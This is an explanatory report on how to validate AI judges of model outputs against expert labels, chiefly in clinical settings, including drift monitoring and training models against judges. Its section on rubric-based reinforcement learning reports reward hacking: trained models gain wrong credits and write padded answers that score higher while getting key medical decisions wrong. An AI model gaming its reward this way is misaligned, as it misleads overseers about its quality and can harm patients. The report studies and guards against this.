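In the 100-output example, E is 0.15 and V is 0.206. With verdicts at 5 cents and labels at $50, the rate is about 5%, so the team should run the judge on about 20 outputs for every one that the expert labels. A budget of $5,000 would buy about 98 labels and 1,900 verdicts and give a standard error of just under 4 points. Almost all of the money should still go to the expert.

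In an experiment on Chatbot Arena data, the researchers estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1. Active selection needed about 40% of the budget required to reach the same precision with the expensive rater alone. On a version of the data with only very clear and very doubtful cases, where active selection should have had a larger advantage, it needed about 50%. However, the expensive rater was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The cheap rater was a small model trained to imitate it, and a judge will rarely match a physician's ratings that closely.

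The researchers could also borrow the settings for that experiment from comparisons of other models. Without such data, they had to label the first 200 examples just to estimate the settings, and the gains were smaller. Many specialist teams don't have 200 labels in total. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing which examples to label by uncertainty was only slightly better than labelling at a fixed random rate. Labelling at a fixed rate beat using the expensive rater alone in all the experiments, so it is the sensible default for a small budget.

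Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a calculation that a team can do before it hires anyone. Kim calls it two-stage sampling: the judge scores all N outputs, and experts then score a random subset. Let n* be the number of expert labels the team would need without a judge, and ρ the correlation between the experts' scores and the scores predicted from the judge's. The number of labels needed with the judge is then

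n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n* / N)

In Kim's example, n* is 200, ρ² is 0.70 and the judge scores 2,000 outputs, so 65 labels can replace 200. With only 400 judged outputs, about 93 labels would be enough. But a ρ² of 0.70 means a correlation of 0.84, which is optimistic for specialist work. The table gives the formula's results for other judges, using the South African jury's Spearman correlations after calibration as a stand-in for ρ.

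| Judge | Correlation with experts | Labels that do the work of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's example | 0.84 | 65 |
| South African jury, diagnosis | 0.67 | About 115 |
| Judge in the 100-output example | 0.62 | About 130 |
| South African jury, patient safety | 0.51 | About 150 |

Even the weakest of these saves a quarter of the labels, which supports Kim's argument that a judge can be useful without agreeing closely with experts.

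A team has to estimate the correlation in advance, usually from a small pilot, and that estimate is imprecise. If 30 pilot labels give a correlation of 0.84, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.92, and the number of labels needed could be anywhere from 33 to 111. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value for the correlation.

Kim also suggests labelling more of the outputs that the judge predicts poorly. With 500 outputs on which ρ² is 0.8 and 500 on which it is 0.3, the best plan needs 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in all. Kim contrasts this with a plan that needs 195, but that plan takes most of its labels from the outputs the judge predicts well. A random sample would need about 101 by the same formula. The largest saving over a random sample in Kim's comparisons is 12.9%.

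### Full scores or quick preferences?

Experts may find it quicker to say which of two scores is closer to the truth than to give their own. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou et al., 2026) presents Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, a method for dividing a budget between these two tasks. Two models score every output. For each output, the method sets the probabilities that an expert gives their own score, only says which model's score is closer, or doesn't see the output. It chooses these probabilities to minimise the variance of the final estimate.

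Preferences are worth buying if they cost little relative to the information they provide. For example, if a preference carries a quarter of the information that a full score adds, it is worth buying some preferences when a full score costs more than four times as much. But preferences can't replace full scores entirely, because knowing that 4 is closer to the truth than 2 doesn't show whether the expert would have given 4 or 5. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance grows without limit as the share of full scores approaches zero.

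They tested the method in simulations and on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. For the requests, they measured how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe", using scores from GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model as the cheap ratings. Confidence intervals were shorter than with full scores alone, and they still contained the right answer about 90% of the time, as intended.

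However, the experiment's conditions are far from a specialist's. The method used 1,000 labelled requests to work out how to spend the budget. The researchers also calculated the preferences from the human scores, so the preferences were never wrong. In the main published result, a full score cost 100 times as much as a preference. But a physician has to read the discharge summary to give either one. If reading takes nine minutes and scoring one more, a preference can save at most a tenth of the time, and the full score is almost certainly the better choice.

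### When a correction can be trusted

All of these corrections for averages require knowing how likely each output was to be chosen for expert labeling. If experts label whichever outputs catch their attention, those probabilities are unknown and no weighting can recover the true average. A team can deliberately oversample some outputs if it keeps a record of doing so. For its expert check, *Tampered ML* (2026), a benchmark on judging machine-learning research, included extra items that models had found hard, then weighted each difficulty group by its share of the full benchmark. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spread its expert labels evenly over the judge's score levels and left them unweighted, so it presents its agreement figures as describing only that sample.

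The labelled outputs must also come from the same population as those the team wants to correct. In the South African study, more than a third of the 3,034 diagnoses came from four models that had no diagnoses in the calibration set. If the jury was harsher or more lenient towards these models than towards the others, the curves would leave that error in the results. A team that compares two models should label outputs from both, because a judge that overrates one model's style will need a different correction for each.

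Prediction-powered inference also requires the judge to be independent of the labels. If a developer used the same 100 labels to choose the judge's prompt, the correction will probably be too small.

Finally, the methods treat the expert's labels as the truth, which Kim acknowledges is often a pragmatic choice in medicine. The corrected pass rate of 73% has a confidence interval of about 65% to 81%, but this accounts only for chance in which outputs the expert saw. If a second, equally qualified expert had passed 80 of the 100 outputs instead of 71, the correction would be zero and the estimate would be 82%, which is outside the interval.

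## When can a judge be trusted, and does that last after release?

Before relying on a judge, a team needs to know how far its test result could be from the truth. If the judge agrees with experts on a share p of n randomly chosen cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

| Cases | Margin on 90% agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 points | 81% to 99% |
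| 100 | 6 points | 84% to 96% |
| 400 | 3 points | 87% to 93% |

The formula gives slightly optimistic results for small sets. For 36 matches in 40 cases, a more accurate range is 77% to 96%, so a team that needs 85% agreement can't tell whether its judge reaches it. Even 90 matches in 100 cases aren't quite enough to tell.

Chance-corrected measures are even less certain. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 40 real eConsults, written questions from one doctor to a specialist. GPT-4.1 drafted a reply to each, and three physicians and four judge models then decided whether the draft agreed with the specialist's reply. The best judge, DeepSeek R1, had a kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' majority verdict, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 (moderate) to 0.90 (almost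 perfect). Halving the interval's width would take about 160 cases. The 0.75 is also probably a little high, because it is the highest of four judges' scores on the same 40 cases.

Wu and colleagues compare this figure with kappas of 0.69 to 0.90 between each physician and the majority. But each physician had helped to decide the majority, which raises those kappas. Comparing agreement with individual physicians is fairer, and it favours the judge. The judge's kappas with them were 0.55 to 0.65, while the physicians' kappas with one another were 0.34 to 0.59.

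The direction of its mistakes is less reassuring. The published kappa and F1 imply that it got 35 of the 40 cases right, and that in all five mistakes it accepted a draft that the physicians thought contradicted the specialist. This assumes that F1 treats agreement with the specialist as the positive class, as the physicians' coding suggests. If so, it caught 15 of the 20 drafts that the physicians thought contradicted the specialist, and its true recall could be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

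### The alternative annotator test

A confidence interval doesn't show how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with the experts it might replace:

1. At least three experts label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen cases, and so does the judge.
2. The team leaves out one expert. For each case, it checks whether the judge or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. A tie counts for both.
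3. The team calculates the share of cases on which the judge was at least as close, and the same share for the expert. It then deducts an allowance from the expert's share because expert labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. The judge beats that expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's reduced share.
5. The team repeats this for every expert and adjusts for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

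The table shows an invented example with three pharmacists, 100 answers and an allowance of 0.2.

| Pharmacist left out | Judge closer | Pharmacist closer | Equally close | Pharmacist's lead | p-value | Does the judge win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 22 | 60 | 0.04 | 0.007 | Yes |
| B | 12 | 18 | 70 | 0.06 | 0.006 | Yes |
| C | 10 | 25 | 65 | 0.15 | 0.19 | No |

The judge passes with two wins out of three, although all three pharmacists were closer to their colleagues than it was. A pass therefore means the judge is good enough given its price, which doesn't require it to be as good as an expert. An allowance of 0.2 may suit a research project, but it is generous for a hospital, where the patient doesn't benefit from the saving. With an allowance of 0.1, the test usually needs 100 to 150 cases.

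Passing also doesn't show that the judge is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test predicts the experts' majority label, or their average rating if they score on a scale. A judge that repeated a mistake most of the panel shared would get full marks.

An overall pass can hide failures on particular criteria. In one of the datasets, six trained annotators scored skin lesions on five features relevant to melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six overall. But on individual features, the models passed the test for colour and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A team should run the test separately on any criterion that matters by itself.

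The result also depends on the panel. If the experts often disagree, the comparisons are noisy and even a good judge will probably fail. A deliberately weak panel can make a poor judge pass, so *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends always reporting how much the human annotators agreed.

Getting three busy specialists to label the same 100 cases is often hard. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version in which each case still needs at least three labels, but any experts can provide them. It repeatedly draws a sample of cases, replaces one human label on each with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by no more than 10%. If the experts' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the judge included must be reliably above 0.56.

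About 100 cases, or 300 labels, were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested with the default prompt. When each judge used the best of several prompts, they passed in 47%, though that figure is probably a little optimistic.

### Three standards of proof

Teams can ask for three kinds of evidence before they trust a judge.

| Standard | Question | Main weakness |
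|---|---|---|
| Agreement threshold | Does the judge match experts at least, say, 85% of the time? | Takes no account of how often experts match one another |
| Non-inferiority | Is the judge nearly as close to the panel as a single expert is? | Easy to pass with a weak panel or a generous margin |
| Same decision | Would the team have made the same choice with expert ratings? | Covers only that choice |

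An agreement threshold is easy to explain, but it can be impossible to reach on tasks where experts differ and too easy where they nearly always agree. Non-inferiority, the standard that MedVAL's best judge met, corrects for this and suits a judge that will be one member of a panel.

If the judge will replace the whole panel, the team should check whether it leads to the same decision. In the German audit, a judge could score well on agreement with the experts and still change more than half of the rating categories. A judge can also agree poorly overall but pick the same winner. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judge models generally chose the same best tool as the specialists but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.067 for a jury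 of models. A hospital using a judge to choose one tool to buy would have made the same choice, but it might not have if it were choosing the worst tool to drop. Agreement on a single winner could also be partly luck, so a team should repeat the comparison on different samples of cases.

The team should choose the standard and the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever standard its judge meets.

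### Why severe errors need a separate test

None of these standards protects against rare, dangerous errors. A judge that misses all 12 severe errors in 400 outputs but is right about everything else still agrees with the experts 97% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that judges are weaker on safety than their overall results indicate. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), a judge matched clinicians' overall preferences at least as well as clinicians matched one another. But on safety, it agreed with the majority of clinicians 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for an individual clinician.

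Wu and colleagues found a related problem with averages. One of their methods split each draft into about 25 claims, checked each one against the specialist's reply and weighted them all equally. Its kappa with the physicians was only 0.40. The physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict.

Testing a judge's recall requires a collection of outputs with confirmed severe errors. If the judge catches all 10 errors in a collection, its true recall could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). If it catches all 30 out of 30, the lower limit is 90%. To show that recall is above 95%, it has to catch 59 out of 59. Li and colleagues recommend using cases with known errors of varying severity, but none of the 49 studies in their review had tested judges this way. Planted errors can make up part of the collection, but it should include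 as many real ones as the team can find.

### Judges in use

Few judges in healthcare have reached routine use. Of the 49 studies, one described a judge in production and four described prototypes.

A much wider release came in November 2026, when UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, announced that its judge for the PDSQI-9 was freely available (WisBusiness, *UW Health*, 2026). Epic, which makes electronic patient record software, hosts the judge and its scoring rules in an open-source repository. Hospitals that don't use Epic's records can also adopt it. Epic has built the PDSQI-9 into its own evaluation tools as well. UW Health uses the judge to check summarization tools before clinicians receive them, and to monitor summaries and clinic notes drafted by AI. The judge flags poor summaries but doesn't correct them.

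Monitoring is a sensible first use, because a clinician can still notice an error that the judge missed. But clinicians who know that a judge has screened a summary may check it less carefully. Croxford and colleagues also tested their judges on only 40 summaries and 31 lists of diagnoses, not on draft clinic notes, which are a different kind of document. Before adopting the judge, a hospital should have physicians label some of its own summaries and notes.

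### What MedJUDGE asks for

Li and colleagues propose a framework called MedJUDGE, which sets stricter requirements as the risk to patients increases. The table gives the main ones.

| | Tier A: low risk | Tier B: moderate risk | Tier C: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Research and teaching | Checking documents that a person will verify | Triage, diagnosis and medication alerts |
| Expert validation | Panel at one site | Specialists from several sites | Panels from several institutions, with replication |
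| Choice of judge | Preferably from a different model family than the system it grades | A different model family | Panel of several families |
| Bias tests | Order, format and length, and others where feasible | Also every critical type, such as demographic bias | All types, plus an external audit |
| Highest error rate for the whole judging system | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Monitoring | Fix the model version and log dates | Recalibrate every quarter | Monitor continuously, with fixed test cases |
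| Records | Model card (a public description of the model) | Validation package | Audit trail and contact with the US regulator, the FDA |

The framework is a useful checklist, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that its numerical limits are untested. The Tier C limit may be unreachable. Three independent judges that are each right 85% of the time give a wrong majority verdict 6.1% of the time, which exceeds that limit. If their errors are correlated at 0.6, as Li and colleagues assume for judges from one model family, the rate rises to 11.4%, which also exceeds the Tier B limit. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench judgments, so it isn't clear what a 5% error rate would mean on such tasks.

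The framework recommends adding experts to the validation panel until each new member changes agreement by less than 0.05. This is a good way to decide how many experts to use, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few cases.

### What can break a validated judge

A validation result applies to one judge, one standard and one kind of output, and any of these can change after release.

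The outputs a judge grades change when a hospital or law firm replaces the model that writes them, or when users start asking different questions. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a judge then agrees less with experts, which can happen even if the judge itself hasn't changed. The French medical study by Belmadani and colleagues supports this, since agreement with experts varied substantially depending on which model had written the answers. A newer model may also make subtler mistakes than the ones the team tested its judge on.

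When a medical guideline, a statute or a leading court decision changes, the standard a judge should apply changes too. A judge will keep applying the old rule if it learned that rule in training or if its rubric still contains it. Li and colleagues recommend giving judges current guidelines to consult, but only one of the 49 studies updated its judge's knowledge in real time.

A judge changes when its provider updates the model, sometimes without notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared how successive versions of judge models scored the same proposals. Moving from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Choosing the new top 30% at random would have replaced about 70%, so the two versions agreed only slightly more than chance on which proposals were best. This is probably because the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, which left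 little basis for ranking them.

Updating a judge doesn't necessarily improve it either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next smallest brought a reliable gain.

If average scores fall, a team needs to know whether the outputs got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates these causes with anchor cases, a fixed set of human-labeled outputs that the judge rescores at intervals. Because the anchors never change, any change in their scores must come from the judge.

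| Scores on anchor cases | Scores on new outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Changed | The outputs have changed |
| Changed | Steady or changed | The judge has changed, and the outputs may have too |
| Steady | Steady | Neither has changed in a way the judge can detect |

MedJUDGE uses the same idea and calls for an alert if performance on the fixed cases moves more than 5% from its starting level. It also recommends a formal review if people override more than 15% of the judge's verdicts.

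Anchor cases are cheap because they need no new labels, but for the same reason they can't detect some problems. If a guideline lowers the maximum dose of a drug, the judge and the anchor labels may both still be based on the old limit, and the scores will stay steady. Old anchors also can't show that the judge misjudges a new model's mistakes. Only new expert labels can reveal these failures.

### Training a model against the judge

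The hardest test for a judge is to serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge wrongly rewards certain answers, the model learns to write more of them, which researchers call reward hacking. The judge's agreement with experts before training is a poor predictor of reward hacking, because the model's answers change during training.

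In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted the judge's decision as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all marked the criterion as unmet.

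| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | Wrong credits in medicine | Wrong credits in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of this judge's new credits were wrong, although its 83% agreement rate might have seemed good enough beforehand. The model trained with it peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

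About 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion, which is another reason to limit each criterion to one fact. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds.

A strong judge can't make up for gaps in the rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training to close such gaps.

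The way a rubric adds up its criteria can also cause harm. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's score on the detailed HealthBench rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the key decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

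The reward was a weighted sum, so a reminder to drink water could add as much to it as a correct decision about urgency, while being much easier to write. The researchers then grouped related criteria, gave credit only when an answer met the whole group, and added conditions that cancelled the credit. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made almost no difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the grading in place of clinicians, so the exact figures are uncertain, but judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model when given no rubric.

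### Do experts prefer the trained models?

Experts have often preferred models trained this way. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* trained a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge from them after about step 120, so the team kept the version from step 100. In a study, 25 machine-learning experts preferred that version's plans to the original model's 70% of the time.

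But the experts considered the trained model's plan more feasible only 36% of the time, and clearer to carry out only 44% of the time. The training judge did not detect this problem. Its efficiency scores rose while those given by Claude fell. If the experts had given only an overall preference, their results would not have shown the problem either.

The medical evidence is also encouraging. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated consultations, with a rubric that included penalties for safety failures. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred it to the original in 87.6% of 97 cases (95% confidence interval about 80% to 93%), in line with the automated scores. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports that a therapy chatbot improved from 0.19 to 0.69 on a scale of therapists' skills. That check used one clinician and 20 sessions, so we don't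 know how other clinicians would rate the chatbot.

All these experts compared an original model with a finished one. They can confirm that training helped overall, but not whether an earlier version would have been better. For checks during training, researchers have relied on stronger models instead of experts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge every 20 steps and looks for a growing gap between their scores. If one judge is more generous by a constant amount, the check still works. It won't detect errors that both judges share, and developers of the most capable models may have no stronger judge to use.

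A team can also take the judge out of training. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the model that can see the rubric to teach a copy that can't. The average gain was 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model can't exploit a judge's mistakes this way, but it will still learn any faults in the rubric. Training with a stronger judge sometimes gave better results.

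### When to collect fresh labels

None of the 49 studies in Li and colleagues' review tested whether a judge stayed accurate over time, so there is little evidence on how often experts should check one. The schedule below combines MedJUDGE's quarterly interval with the sample sizes above. It would suit a moderate-risk use, such as monitoring discharge summaries.

| When | What experts label |
|---|---|
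| Before release | 100 random outputs, plus a separate set with at least 30 severe errors |
| Every quarter | 30 random recent outputs, including some the judge passed |
| A new model writes the outputs | 50 of its outputs, before anyone relies on their scores |
| The judge changes | Nothing new if the held-out test set is still up to date, since the new version can score that |
| A guideline or law changes | Any anchor cases it affects, plus 20 to 30 new outputs on the same subject |
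| A team trains a model against the judge | 30 pairs of answers from the original and trained models, at each of several stages |

At $50 a label, the quarterly check costs $1,500 and can detect only large changes. If the judge normally disagrees with experts on 10% of outputs, a sample of 30 would contain seven or more disagreements by chance less than 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold for a full review. If disagreement had risen to 25%, this rule would detect the change about 65% of the time in one quarter and 88% of the time within two. Pooling four quarters gives 120 labels and a margin of error of about 5 points, provided nothing important changed during the year.

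For a model in training, experts would have to prefer its answers in at least 20 of the 30 pairs for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If their preference stops growing while the judge's scores keep rising, the team should stop training or go back to an earlier version.

The team can use quarterly labels twice, first to test the current judge and then, once the result is recorded, to tune the next version. The anchor cases should stay out of tuning. Otherwise, the judge may learn their labels, and its scores on them may no longer show when its scoring of other cases has changed.
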